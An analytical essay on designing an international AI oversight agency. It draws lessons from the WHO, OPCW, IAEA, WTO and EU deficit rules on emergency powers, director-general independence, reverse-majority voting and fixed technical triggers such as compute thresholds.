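A declaration can harm the affected country, partly because the WHO's recommendations are not binding. Other governments may react by closing their borders to that country, even if the recommendations advise against it. In May 2026 the WHO warned that such closures have "no basis in science" and can damage local economies. Governments presumably accept this risk because each expects to need warning of foreign outbreaks more often than it expects to be the source of one.

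The OPCW's record also suggests that states may object to giving an agency's staff a power even when its legal force is weak. Its investigators' reports impose no penalty by themselves, yet dozens of states declined to support letting them name perpetrators. The investigators accuse a government of a crime, whereas the WHO director-general accuses nobody by declaring a health emergency, since a country can have an outbreak without breaking any rule. Outbreaks also grow while diplomats arrange a meeting, which is a reason to let one person decide. The WHO's case combines urgency, the absence of blame and non-binding advice, so it is impossible to tell from this case alone how much each matters. States probably would not have granted the power if the advice were binding, but probably also needed the urgency and the absence of blame.

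The Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty that WHO members adopted in 2025, will be a better test. It relies on the director-general's determinations, which will automatically have legal effects for its parties. In July 2026 members were still negotiating its central annex, on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the benefits of research on them (WHO (2026)). If most members eventually join and leave the decision with the director-general, binding consequences will seem less of an obstacle than they do now.

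### An emergency power for an AI agency

The WHO's example gives little reason to expect states to let an AI agency's director-general declare an emergency that would oblige every member to stop its largest training runs. An AI emergency would probably also begin with one company's model, so declaring it would sound more like an accusation than announcing a virus does. If the company were American or Chinese, its government would want at least a vote on the declaration, and probably a veto.

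The director-general could instead declare the emergency alone, while only the council could order a halt. After a declaration, members would have to report their large training runs within a day and explain any departure from the agency's advice. Governments are more likely to accept this, but it may be too weak, since many of them waited weeks to act after the COVID-19 alarm. The agency would also depend more than the WHO does on what the affected state chose to tell it, because foreign doctors can identify a virus in a traveller, but a dangerous model may leave no trace outside its data centre.

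A compromise would let the director-general order a pause of perhaps two weeks that lapses unless the council extends it. Some draft AI treaties give the head of the agency a similar temporary power over thresholds. Members would set the time limit in advance, as they would the ceiling in the model of advice and delegation.

The limit would also affect how soon the director-general acted. In January 2020 several experts hesitated over declaring an emergency, even though the declaration would bind no one. An official whose false alarm would idle billions of dollars' worth of chips would have far more reason to wait for better evidence, but a mistaken two-week pause would do much less harm than a mistaken indefinite one.

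## How member states control a director-general and staff

A director-general deciding whether to order such a pause would also have to consider the risk of losing the job. Governments can influence an agency's staff without voting on a finding. They choose the director-general, pay the inspectors, write their instructions and own much of the intelligence they work from. An agency needs most of these controls, because without them nobody could remove incompetent staff, but an accused state and its allies can also use them against staff who are doing their jobs well.

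### Appointment and reappointment

At the OPCW, the conference appoints the director-general on the council's recommendation for four years, renewable once. If the council treats the recommendation as a substantive decision, its two-thirds rule lets fourteen governments block a second term just by abstaining. When the council acted on the staff's first report blaming Syria, in 2020, twelve members voted against or abstained, two short of the number that could block a second term. A director-general can therefore come close to losing the job over a finding that a large majority of the council supports.

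Fernando Arias published that report during his first term, and the members still gave him a second. The convention doesn't allow a third, so he left in July 2026, and Sabrina Dallafior, a Swiss diplomat, succeeded him. His last reports still did not say that Syria had met the council's conditions. It is easier for an official to be this firm when he can't be reappointed, but Arias had also been blunt when he still needed the members' votes for a second term, so the term limit explains his firmness only in part, if at all.

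When members choose a head by consensus, each has a veto. The United States dropped its opposition to Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala as head of the World Trade Organization only after Joe Biden won the 2020 election, according to Third World Network. Consensus probably favours candidates who have never offended a large member.

The IAEA's statute doesn't limit the number of terms a director-general can serve, and Hans Blix served four. When Mohamed ElBaradei sought his third, the United States objected that two were enough for the head of any UN agency. It also opposed him because he had contradicted American claims about Iraq's nuclear programme before the 2003 invasion and would not call Iran's violations non-compliance. The *Washington Post* reported in December 2004 that US officials had listened to his phone calls with Iranian diplomats, looking for material to use against him. But the United States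 found no rival with enough support, and in June 2005 it joined the rest of the Board in reappointing him. ElBaradei had adopted his milder wording on Iran before this campaign and kept it afterwards, so the threat of losing his post does not seem to have changed his reports.

### The removal of José Bustani

The United States had more success at the OPCW. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became its first director-general in May 1997. Three years later the conference renewed his appointment by acclamation, which would have kept him in office until May 2005.

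On February 28, 2002, the US ambassador to the OPCW asked Bustani to resign, citing complaints that included poor financial management, a lack of transparency and the destruction of staff morale. Bustani has long said that the real reason was Iraq. He was trying to bring it into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there while Washington was preparing its case for war. John Bolton, who led the American campaign to remove him, insisted that the problem was Bustani's management. Both explanations may be partly true. Complaints about his management could explain why so few governments defended him, but Iraq better explains why Washington was in such a hurry.

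On March 21 the United States put a motion of no confidence to the council. Seventeen members supported it, five opposed it and 18 abstained, leaving it 11 votes short. The United States then called for a special session of the conference. According to Bustani, it also threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed. On April 22 the conference dismissed him with immediate effect by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

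Moving the vote on Bustani's removal from the council to the conference decided the outcome, because abstentions count against a motion in the council but not in the conference. The council motion failed with 17 votes to 5, which would have been enough to pass under the conference's rule. In the conference, fewer than half of the 98 members taking part voted to remove Bustani, so he would have kept his post under the council's rule.

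Bustani took his case to the International Labour Organization's tribunal, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. The OPCW argued that the judges had no jurisdiction over a political decision. In *Judgment No. 2232* (July 2003), the tribunal rejected this argument and set the dismissal aside. The judges held that ending an international official's appointment early is an administrative decision, whatever the motive. They reasoned that a fixed term protects the independence of an agency's head, and that if members could end it at will, officials would be "vulnerable to pressures and to political change". Dismissal might be lawful for grave misconduct, but only after an independent and impartial body had heard the official's defence. Bustani had answered the charges only before the governments voting on them.

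The Administrative Tribunal awarded him his salary up to May 2005, minus what the OPCW had paid him when he left, plus €5,000 in costs and €50,000 for moral injury. He had asked for €1 million for moral injury, which he meant to give to the OPCW's programme for developing countries. He did not ask for his job back, and his successor had by then held it for a year.

The ruling gives the next director-general little practical protection. The OPCW paid the modest damages out of its members' contributions, so the United States got the result it wanted and bore only part of the expense. *Casenote*, a commentary on the judgment, raises a different problem, which is that the head of an agency is more than an employee. A director-general has to negotiate with governments, and one whom most of them distrust may be unable to do the job even without misconduct. The OPCW similarly argued that the lack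 of confidence in Bustani endangered the organization. But if he was right about the American threat, much of that danger came from the United States itself.

### Money, staff and instructions

Cutting an agency's budget is a cruder control, because it also hurts staff who had nothing to do with the dispute. *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?* (Heldt, Mello and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples. After UN inspectors criticized the World Health Organization's work on local health systems in 1993, member states froze its regular budget and major donors cut their funding. The United States stopped paying UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, after the agency admitted Palestine in 2011. If one government's voluntary grants pay for an inspection team, the inspectors have a reason to take other governments' cases first, even if nobody threatens them.

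Governments can also lend their own officials to an agency, an arrangement called secondment. These officials expect to return to their ministries, and Heldt and colleagues note that they are likely to put their governments' interests first. Permanent professional staff are harder to steer, partly because people with the same training tend to develop a shared view of what the agency is for. Many of the UN inspectors in Iraq after the 1991 war were on loan from governments. After reports that American intelligence had used their mission to eavesdrop on Iraq's military, the Security Council replaced it in 1999 with one whose inspectors were UN employees. An AI agency might have to borrow engineers from companies as well as governments, and those engineers would know that they might work for their old employers again.

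The wording of a mandate can restrict staff before a case begins, as it did with the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission. A vague mandate leaves more to staff judgment but makes it easier to accuse staff of exceeding it.

Members can make staff report on a schedule, or wait for someone to complain. Political scientists call these methods "police patrols" and "fire alarms". Reporting duties also affect when staff publish. Rafael Grossi's 2025 report on Iran, which the IAEA's Board had requested, came two weeks before Israel attacked. A council's deadline may force staff to publish before they have settled their doubts, or at a time they would not have chosen.

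Control of intelligence is the hardest of these controls to see from outside. In the Syrian reactor case, the IAEA got the American evidence months late. Inspectors see only what a government chooses to share and often can't show it to the accused state, but they can still test it. In March 2003 ElBaradei told the Security Council that documents supposedly showing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. An AI agency would be in a weak position if it learned about hidden data centres mainly from American intelligence. It would need its own sources, such as commercial satellite images and chip sales records that every member had to file.

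### Grossi's campaign for another job

The Iran case also shows what can happen when a serving director-general wants a different post. Argentina nominated Grossi for UN secretary-general in November 2025, when he had about two years left at the IAEA. Two months earlier, the UN General Assembly had stated in *Revitalization of the work of the General Assembly* (2025) that candidates with UN jobs "should consider suspending their work" to avoid conflicts of interest. Rebeca Grynspan, a Costa Rican rival, stepped down as head of the UN's trade and development agency, but Grossi stayed in his post. According to PassBlue's *Grossi Holds On to His IAEA Job While Running for UN Boss* (2026), he replied that the text obliged him only to consider suspending his work, and that his responsibilities required him to continue.

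Grossi's candidacy for UN secretary-general gave the five permanent members of the Security Council a power over him that the IAEA's statute does not. He became head of the IAEA in 2019 with 24 of the Board's 35 votes, and no single government could have stopped him. A secretary-general needs nine votes in the Security Council, and any permanent member can veto a candidate. A former UN official told PassBlue that Russia might use its veto to press Grossi over Zaporizhzhia, the Ukrainian nuclear plant that Russian forces occupy. Ezequiel Jiménez Martínez, a researcher in international law, expected Grossi to avoid angering the United States. Sam Daws, who had worked in Kofi Annan's office at the UN, thought Grossi's record was that of a fairly neutral civil servant.

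Jean Krasno, who leads a campaign for a woman secretary-general, criticized Grossi for speaking about Iran's non-compliance shortly before the June 2025 attacks. His remarks are weak evidence of bias, because the Board had asked for his report months earlier and itself made the finding of non-compliance. In December 2025, Iran publicly opposed his candidacy for UN secretary-general because he had not condemned the American and Israeli strikes on its nuclear sites (Vilches Arguello 2025, *Iran Opposes Grossi’s UN Secretary-General Candidacy*).

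Grossi's campaign gave him a strong reason to be vague about Iran, because he needed all five permanent members, and the three Western ones backed the September 2026 resolution while Russia and China opposed it. When he asked Iran in November for no more than "incremental steps", he may have been protecting his candidacy, or he may have thought a modest request was the best way to get inspectors back in. Outsiders can't tell which, and this uncertainty damages the agency even if his motives were good.

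The contest to succeed António Guterres was still undecided on December 1, a month before he was due to leave (Farge and Brunnstrom, *Ecuador's Espinosa quits UN chief race as Nusseibeh gains ground*, 2026). In the Security Council's tenth informal poll, on November 30, Grossi received seven votes in favour and eight against, with three permanent members opposed, according to leaked results (Enikos, *ΟΗΕ*, 2026). Three had also opposed him ten days earlier (Reuters, *Two Veto-Wielding Powers Reject Costa Rica's Grynspan as UN Chief in Poll*, 2026). The ballots don't identify the countries, but Russia and China can account for only two of the three, so at least one Western sponsor of the Iran resolution also voted against him. If he was trying to please the West, he had not fully succeeded. Many governments also wanted a woman, so the result can't be read as a verdict on his work in Iran.

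### Whether tighter control means less slack

Heldt and colleagues looked for the conditions behind agency slack in sixteen UN institutions, including the IAEA and the WHO. They used qualitative comparative analysis, in which researchers score each case from 0 to 1 on how fully it shows slack and each possible cause. They then look for one or more combinations of causes that consistently occur with slack.

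The study found two combinations of conditions. In the first, staffing rules favour the secretariat, and outsiders such as charities and companies have wide access to the organization. The second combines similar staffing rules with a vague mandate and authority spread across many departments. An AI agency could easily fit the first description, since it would want independent engineers and would have to work closely with AI companies.

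The study can't observe slack directly, so it counts government responses that are signs of slack. Hiring an outside evaluator, setting up a monitoring committee, cutting the budget and cutting staff each count as one sign. One sign gives a score of 0.3, two give 0.7, and three or more give 1. The UN's trade and development agency scored 1, partly because voluntary contributions fell from $36.8 million in 2007 to $30.7 million in 2010. The International Civil Aviation Organization, whose members are closely involved in running it, scored 0.

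Heldt and colleagues acknowledge that governments also cut budgets for other reasons. This is a serious weakness when the study is applied to an inspection agency, because if governments punished its staff for an accurate finding, the punishment would count as evidence of slack. The study even counts UNESCO's admission of Palestine as slack by the secretariat, although governments had voted for it. Its results are better evidence of which arrangements annoy governments than of which ones make staff misbehave.

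In *More Control*, Jankauskas, Bayerlein and Knill question whether tighter control reduces slack. They measured both in eight organizations and studied four closely. The International Labour Organization and the UN refugee agency fitted the usual expectation that tighter control means less slack. But NATO's staff did not slack despite weaker control, and the International Monetary Fund had a high risk of slack despite strong control. *More Control* suggests that mutual trust and shared perceptions of outside challenges also matter. Two exceptions don't refute the general rule, and scholars don't agree on how to measure control. *More Control* rates NATO's control as weaker, but Heldt and colleagues cite NATO as an organization designed to leave its staff little room for independent action.

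### Protections and their costs

A non-renewable term, perhaps of seven years, would free a director-general from worrying about reappointment, but it could also leave members with a bad director-general for longer. If problems are equally likely to emerge at any point in the term, members would wait an average of three and a half years for it to end, compared with two years under a four-year term. The director-general might also still want another post afterwards. An AI agency could require its head to resign before campaigning for one, though this would discourage some able diplomats from taking the job.

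Allowing removal only for serious misconduct would protect a director-general like Bustani, but it would also protect one who is honest but incompetent. As a compromise, members could remove a director-general without proving misconduct, but only by a vote of two-thirds of the whole membership, so that abstentions count against removal. The treaty should also suspend any dismissal for misconduct until a tribunal has ruled. The drawback is that the head's authority could be in doubt for a long time, since the ruling in Bustani's case took a year.

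Compulsory contributions set by a formula, known as assessed funding, make it harder for donors to reward or punish particular work. A large member can still refuse to pay, as the United States did at UNESCO. If the largest contributor paid 22 percent of the budget, a reserve of the same size would replace its contribution for a year. But if an AI agency set contributions by computing power, the United States might owe about three-quarters of the budget and could close the agency by withholding it. A cap on each member's share would prevent this, but countries with little AI would then have to pay for inspecting those with a lot.

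Publishing inspectors' dissents would make it harder for a government to get a report softened in private, because the original view would still appear. But it would also give accused states something to quote, and some inspectors might write more cautiously for a public audience. The agency would have to leave out the dissenters' names, since an engineer from Shanghai or San Francisco may want to work there again.

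## Rules that let a technical decision stand unless it is overturned

Governments that fail to remove a director-general or soften a report can still try to defeat the staff's decision in the council. Their chances depend partly on what happens if the council decides nothing. Under most voting rules, a staff proposal has no effect until enough governments approve it. Under a reverse-majority rule, it takes effect unless a specified majority votes against it. Under negative consensus, it takes effect unless every member agrees to reject it.

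### How the default changes the result

Suppose a council of fifteen governments votes on a staff finding that one member state failed to declare a training run. Six support the finding, five oppose it and four abstain.

| Rule | Votes needed | Result | Fewest supporters the finding needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority must approve | 8 in favour | Fails | 8 |
| Majority must reject | 8 against | Stands | None, if 8 abstain |
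| Three-quarters must reject | 12 against | Stands | None, if 4 abstain |
| Negative consensus | Every member agrees to reject | Stands | 1 |

The four abstainers help the accused state under the first rule and the staff under the others. The accused state needs three of them to keep abstaining if a majority must approve the decision, but it needs three to vote in its favor if a majority must reject the decision. Persuading a government to abstain is much easier than persuading it to defend a suspected violator in public.

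The default also matters when the staff choose a point on a scale, such as the strictness of a safeguard. Suppose the staff raise a safeguard from 2 to 7, when one powerful member wants 0 and another wants 10. If both members must agree on a replacement, the level stays at 7, because one would accept only a lower level and the other only a higher one. If either member can restore the prior level, the one that wants 0 will return it to 2.

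Staff who foresee this have much more freedom when both members must agree on a replacement than when either can restore the old position. Under the first rule, any choice from 0 to 10 will stand, but if the staff chose 12, the members would agree to bring it back to 10. Under the second, the staff can't usefully move from 2, because any step towards one member takes them away from the other.

The first rule therefore gives staff the most freedom when governments disagree most. If the two members wanted 4 and 6, the safe range would shrink to 2 units. This is awkward for an AI agency because the United States and China are far apart, and each would see before signing how much freedom their disagreement would give the staff. They could limit that freedom by fixing a permitted range in advance. At least one draft AI agreement instead gives governments a veto over staff decisions, which is closer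 to the rule that lets either member restore the old position.

### Inspections that go ahead unless the council stops them

The Chemical Weapons Convention makes it very hard to block a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of a site in one state at the request of another. The site can be anywhere in the accused state, declared or not. Under *Article IX*, the inspection proceeds unless three-quarters of all council members vote against it within 12 hours of receiving the request.

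That means 31 of the 41 members must object to stop the inspection. Neither the requesting state nor the accused state may vote. If both sit on the council, 39 voting members remain, and the inspection goes ahead if nine of them do not object. The council may stop an inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention, and its debates may not delay the inspectors.

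This default covers only access. After the visit, the inspectors report facts, and the council considers whether there was any non-compliance. It also considers whether the requesting state abused its right, in which case that state may have to pay some of the cost.

The 1996 treaty banning nuclear test explosions has the opposite default. At least 30 of its council's 51 members must approve an inspection within 96 hours of the request, according to the text in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996). If 25 members wanted an inspection, 10 opposed it and 16 abstained, it would not take place. Under the chemical weapons rule it would go ahead, because a council of that size would need 39 objections to stop it.

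The United States and China settled the test ban treaty's rule for approving inspections between them in the last weeks of the talks. The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) describes a dispute between a "red light" system, in which inspectors go unless the council stops them, and a "green light" system, in which they wait for approval. The United States wanted the red light system because a violator could destroy evidence while diplomats argued. China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel worried more about political harassment and spying on military sites, and wanted two-thirds or three-quarters of the council to approve each inspection.

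The chair of the talks proposed approval by a simple majority. American negotiators said they could accept that, but China made clear it would not sign, and in August 1996 the United States accepted the threshold of 30. An AI treaty would probably reopen this argument between the same two governments. Their positions might differ now that the United States has the most data centres to protect.

An inspection is hard to start but fairly easy to continue. The team must send the council a progress report within 25 days of approval, and the inspection then continues unless 26 members vote to stop it within 72 hours. The most intrusive steps need fresh approval, with 26 votes in favour required to drill for samples or to stay beyond 60 days. If the team itself recommends ending the inspection, its recommendation stands unless 34 members object. The treaty has never entered into force, so no council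 has voted under these rules.

### Why no state has requested a challenge inspection

By July 2025 the Chemical Weapons Convention had been in force for 28 years and no member had ever requested a challenge inspection, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). That October the director-general reminded the council that, under the convention, the secretariat "cannot initiate any investigation" (OPCW). The strong default therefore protects a procedure that only governments can start.

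Member states had reasons to suspect Syria. OPCW staff had long doubted its declaration of its stockpile. When the United States, Britain and France bombed Syria after the Douma attack, they fired 76 missiles at a single site, the Barzah research centre. In *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Greengarden argues that the three countries should have requested an inspection instead, since they clearly knew where the site was.

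OPCW inspectors had visited Barzah under a council decision and reported nothing improper. But Syria had more than five weeks' notice of the first visit. A challenge inspection requires only 12 hours' notice, so it might have found more.

One reason for the lack of requests is that governments have found easier ways to get help. They have asked the staff for ad hoc missions, including in Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and Britain. After many attacks, states only needed samples from their own territory analysed, which did not require a challenge inspection of another country. But ad hoc missions are a poor substitute when a state is hiding a weapons store.

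The accused state can reject the boundary that the requesting state has drawn around a hidden site and propose another within 24 hours of the inspectors' arrival. If talks fail, the inspectors go to the accused state's line and negotiate there for up to 72 hours. If there is still no agreement, the accused state's line becomes final, as Greengarden explains. The council can hardly stop the inspection, but the accused state can delay it for days and perhaps keep a suspicious building outside the boundary.

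An inspection that found nothing would also be embarrassing. Laura Holgate, a former White House official, warned that if the OPCW inspected Syria and found nothing, Russia would use the result to discredit it. Bertha (2021), in *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention*, adds that this problem gets worse with time, because the first challenge inspection will attract huge attention and people will expect a clear answer. A state that requests an inspection must also supply the information behind its suspicion, which could expose its intelligence sources.

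China, Iran and Russia have argued that states must exhaust other consultations before requesting a challenge inspection. The convention's text contradicts this, since it tells states to try consultation "without prejudice to the right" to request an inspection. But a government that expects this dispute has one more reason not to request one. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had also not named the airports or other entry points that inspectors would use, although the convention requires them to.

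The threat of inspection may have deterred some violations without anyone seeing it, but it did not deter Syria. The most likely explanation for the silence is that the requesting government would bear most of the political risk, while every member would share the benefit of catching a violator.

### Negative consensus in trade disputes

Trade disputes provide much more evidence, because governments bring them often. Under the trade agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization (WTO), a panel of experts could find that a country had broken the rules, but the ruling took effect only if every member, including the losing country, accepted it. In 1993 and 1994, the European Community blocked two rulings against European restrictions on banana imports.

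When the WTO opened in January 1995, its members reversed the default for dispute reports. A report now takes effect unless every member agrees to reject it, and the winner has no reason to agree. In 1997 Europe lost a third banana case and could not block the result. Two years later the WTO authorized the United States to retaliate against about $191 million of European trade a year.

The banana cases are unusually good evidence that defaults matter, because the dispute was much the same before and after the rule changed. They also show that a default can do little to secure compliance. Europe did not settle with the Latin American exporters until 2009, twelve years after the ruling it could not block.

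No WTO member has ever managed to get a dispute report rejected. But the 1995 rules required ordinary consensus to appoint judges to the Appellate Body, which heard appeals against panel reports, so any government could block an appointment. The body had seven members, who served four-year terms renewable once, and each appeal needed three of them.

The United States complained that the judges were creating obligations that governments had never accepted, treating their own earlier rulings as precedents and missing deadlines. It blocked the reappointment of one judge in 2016, under Barack Obama, and then every appointment under Donald Trump. In December 2019 the number of judges fell to one, so the body could no longer hear new appeals. The last judge's term ended in November 2020, and Joe Biden's administration continued to block replacements.

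A country that loses before a panel can now appeal to a body with no judges. The panel's report can't take effect while the appeal is pending, so the appeal blocks it indefinitely. Losing governments have thereby regained most of the veto they gave up in 1995, although the voting rule hasn't changed. The United States made such an appeal in January 2023, after panels had ruled against its tariffs on steel and aluminium. The European Union, China and several others agreed in 2020 to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators, but the United States did not join them.

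The American campaign partly fits the model by Malis and colleagues, in which a powerful state leaves a body that serves the other members too well. But the United States stayed in the WTO and disabled the part it disliked. The model also gives too little weight to the substance of the complaint. Some other governments shared parts of the American criticism, so resentment at losing does not fully explain it.

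### Deficit fines in the euro area

Countries that use the euro have promised to keep their annual budget deficits below 3 percent of national income. The European Commission, the EU's executive, monitors the deficits, but finance ministers had to approve each penalty by a large weighted majority, called a qualified majority. In 2003 France and Germany gathered enough votes to block the Commission's next step against them. From 1999 to early 2012 the Commission opened 36 deficit procedures, and none led to a fine.

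European Union governments accepted a new default in 2011, during the debt crisis. Under *Regulation (EU) No 1173/2011* (2011), ministers first vote in the normal way on whether a country has failed to take effective action. If they find that it has failed, the Commission has 20 days to recommend a fine of 0.2 percent of the country's annual output, and it must do so. The fine then counts as adopted unless a qualified majority of ministers rejects it within 10 days.

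*Reforming the Stability and Growth Pact in Times of Crisis* (Seng and Biesenbender, 2012) estimated what this would do. It used debts, deficits, borrowing costs and other indicators to rank governments by how much they were likely to favour penalties. In one hypothetical case, Greece was the accused and the other euro countries had 201 weighted votes.

Under the old rule, 53 of those votes could block a fine, and Spain held the deciding position. Under the new one, opponents would need 149 votes representing at least 62 percent of the population to stop one, and the deciding position moved to Austria, which was much stricter. Seng and Biesenbender therefore expected more penalties, but they also assumed that the Commission would always want strict enforcement.

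The first serious test came on July 12, 2016, when ministers agreed that Spain and Portugal had not taken effective action. This started the procedure for fines of up to roughly €2 billion for Spain and €360 million for Portugal. Both countries asked for leniency. On July 27 the Commission recommended cancelling the fines, as the regulation allows, and in August the ministers allowed the cancellation. Politico reported at the time that Wolfgang Schäuble, Germany's finance minister and usually a defender of strict budgets, had lobbied commissioners against the fines.

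Once the Commission had recommended no fine, the new default did not help those who wanted one. Under the regulation's wording, they would have needed a qualified majority to amend the recommendation. The ministers who preferred leniency did not need to vote against the Commission, because it had already accepted their argument.

Unlike an inspection agency's staff, the Commission's members are politicians, one from each EU country, although they promise to act independently. Jean-Claude Juncker, then its president, said in May 2016 that the Commission had given France leeway on its deficit "because it is France". A secretariat of engineers might have behaved differently, though governments could have pressured it too.

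The same regulation has a separate penalty for governments that misreport their figures, with no reverse-majority rule. Ministers used it in 2015 to fine Spain about €19 million because officials in Valencia had hidden health spending. That fine passed under ordinary voting, while the much larger ones failed despite the reverse-majority rule. The small sum and fairly clear facts probably mattered more than the voting rule.

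### Whether the conflict simply moves elsewhere

In all three cases, the default rule protected one step, but the process stopped at a different one. The council could hardly have refused an inspection, but the states that distrusted Syria never requested one. The United States could not block reports on trade disputes, so it blocked the appointment of judges. Governments that wanted to spare Spain and Portugal could influence the Commission before it made a recommendation.

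The trade case is the best evidence that when a rule closes off opponents' usual way of resisting decisions, they find another. Before 1995, a losing government could block a report, so it had little need to fight over who wrote it. Opponents took two decades to shift to that fight, and in that time the Appellate Body decided more than a hundred appeals. The default therefore achieved a good deal, even though a powerful member eventually defeated it.

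The European case is harder to interpret. If most governments already opposed the fines, the Commission may only have spared them from having to reject its recommendation. The default would then have changed who took responsibility but not the result. The chemical weapons case is even weaker evidence, because governments chose not to make a request at all. They would probably have been just as reluctant if the council had needed to approve it.

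Treaty drafters can apply this comparison by looking for every step that a government can stop by doing nothing. Appointments are the obvious example. The treaty could keep inspectors and appeal judges in office until members choose successors, so that blocking an appointment would not leave the post empty. But a government that liked the current judges could then block their replacements. A better rule might give members six months to agree and then fill the post by lot from a list they had already approved.

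### Legal and democratic objections

*The Reverse Majority Voting under the 'Six Pack'* (2014) examines whether the EU's new voting method is compatible with its treaties. The treaties require a qualified majority in favour of a deficit fine, but the 2011 regulation made the fine take effect unless a qualified majority opposed it. The regulation is an ordinary law, which can't normally change a voting rule set by a treaty.

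Defenders can reply that the regulation rests on other treaty articles, which allow extra measures for euro countries. Ministers have also already decided, by a normal vote, that the country failed to act, so defenders can say the fine only follows from the ministers' own decision. This is reasonable, but a country facing a €2 billion fine would surely have challenged it in court. The fines never took effect, so neither Spain nor Portugal had reason to try. Drafters of an AI agreement can avoid the problem by writing the default into the treaty itself, as the chemical weapons and trade negotiators did.

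A default can also make a staff error harder to correct, because a mistaken finding stands if governments are too busy, divided or indifferent to overturn it. The best remedy is an appeal to independent judges, with the penalty suspended until they rule. That makes the choice of judges much more important, as the WTO's members discovered.

Christine Lagarde, then France's finance minister, objected to automatic penalties in 2010 on democratic grounds, saying that a country's fate could not be "left in the hands of experts alone". Voters can remove a minister but not an inspector. The usual reply is that elected governments agreed to the rule and can still overturn a decision. That is convincing when a simple majority can overturn it, but much less so under negative consensus, where even the side that won would have to agree. A better defence of the WTO's rule is that its members wanted something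 close to a court.

Requiring approval also favors one side, because it lets a minority block action. In Seng and Biesenbender's hypothetical case against Germany, 48 of the remaining 184 votes could block a penalty under the old rule. The countries that had kept their promises also had governments elected by their citizens. Still, letting decisions stand by default can help ministers avoid responsibility, since each minister can tell voters that the decision took effect without the minister's support. Agencies could reduce this problem by holding a recorded vote on every important decision, even when the decision would stand without one.

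### Where an AI agency could use such a rule

Starting an inquiry is the decision best suited to this kind of rule. Companies can delete training logs in minutes, while an unnecessary visit does little harm, most of which an apology can repair. If missing a breach is nine times as bad as making a pointless visit, inspectors should go whenever the chance of a breach exceeds 10 percent. A council that had to approve each visit would often demand much stronger evidence. A treaty could instead let a visit go ahead within 24 hours unless twelve of the council's fifteen members voted against it. It should also let the staff propose visits, because governments may never request them, as experience with chemical weapons has shown.

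The same default suits continuing an inspection, except for the most intrusive steps. A leak of a company's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, could cause severe harm, so inspectors should need eight votes to copy them, much as inspectors under the test ban treaty need approval to drill. Routine technical rules, such as how to count training operations, could also take effect unless members objected, as the EU's delegated acts do.

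The council should not vote on what the inspectors measured or concluded, because a vote can't change how much power a data centre used. It can still publish its disagreement. Deciding formally whether a state is in breach is harder. A reverse-majority rule seems reasonable for narrow failures that need little interpretation, such as a late declaration or missing records. For a disputed training run, the rule would be defensible only with an appeal, and even then the United States and China would probably refuse it.

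Severe penalties should need governments' approval, because governments have to carry them out. An automatic penalty may also make staff reluctant to report the breach that triggers it, as some WHO advisers hesitated over an alarm they thought too drastic. The treaty could require staff to report whether the conditions for a penalty were met, and let only the governments waive the penalty, in a recorded vote. Under that rule, in 2016 the Commission would have had to report that fines were due for Spain and Portugal, and ministers who wanted to spare the two countries would have had to vote to cancel them.

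## Fixed technical triggers and staff judgment

The euro area's deficit fines started from a fixed number, but ministers and the Commission had to make several judgments before imposing a penalty. With a fixed trigger, drafters set a measurable threshold in advance, and crossing it brings a stated consequence without any further decision. An AI treaty might say, for instance, that if a state fails to declare a training run above 10²⁶ operations, it may not import AI chips for a year. Neither the staff nor the council could then spare an ally or target a rival, although somebody would still have to establish how large the run was.

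### Who pays for the decision, and when

Lawyers would call that threshold a rule. The alternative is a standard, such as a ban on training "dangerously capable" models, which leaves officials to work out what the words mean in each case. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) defines a rule as a law whose content lawmakers decide before anyone acts, and a standard as one whose content is decided afterwards. Rules usually take more work to write, while standards take more work to use, both for the people deciding what they may do and for whoever judges them later.

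Suppose negotiators spend 100 units of effort agreeing on a compute threshold and 10 agreeing on a vague standard. Each case then takes 1 unit to settle under the threshold and 4 under the standard. After 30 cases, the threshold has taken less total effort. An agency that reviewed hundreds of runs a year would recover the extra negotiating effort quickly, but one that expected three disputes a decade would not. If the threshold went out of date every year and had to be renegotiated from scratch, it would save effort only if the agency settled more than 30 cases a year.

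Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out how it applies to them. A computation threshold has this advantage for AI companies, which know roughly how much computation a training run will use before they start it but can't know whether inspectors will later call the model dangerous.

A fixed trigger may still lead to worse decisions than staff judgment. Suppose an agency reviews 100 training runs, of which 10 are dangerous. The trigger misses 3 of the dangerous runs and flags 20 safe ones. Expert staff who examine every run miss 1 dangerous run and flag 8 safe ones. If a missed run does 50 units of harm and a false alarm does 1, the total harm is 3 × 50 + 20 = 170 units with the trigger and 50 + 8 = 58 with staff review.

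But the council can overturn the staff's findings. If it overturns a third of the nine correct ones, another three dangerous runs escape, and the staff's loss rises to 4 × 50 + 8 = 208. The fixed line then does better, because the council doesn't vote on it. With these harm values, the ranking reverses once the council overturns about a quarter of the correct findings. If a missed run did less harm than 12 false alarms, the staff would stay ahead even with a third of their correct findings overturned. The case for a fixed line therefore depends more on how often the council overturns correct findings than on how good the experts are.

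### The IAEA's significant quantity

Nuclear inspectors have long used a fixed threshold called the significant quantity. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary defines it as roughly the amount of nuclear material at which inspectors can no longer rule out that someone could build a bomb. The threshold is 8 kilograms for plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent uranium-235), and 75 kilograms of uranium-235 for less enriched uranium. These figures allow for losses in processing, so they are not the smallest amounts that could make a bomb.

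Inspectors use the number mainly to decide how thoroughly to inspect. They plan their work at a plant so that they can conclude that nobody has diverted a significant quantity during an accounting period. How often they visit also depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into bomb parts. The glossary's estimate is 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium.

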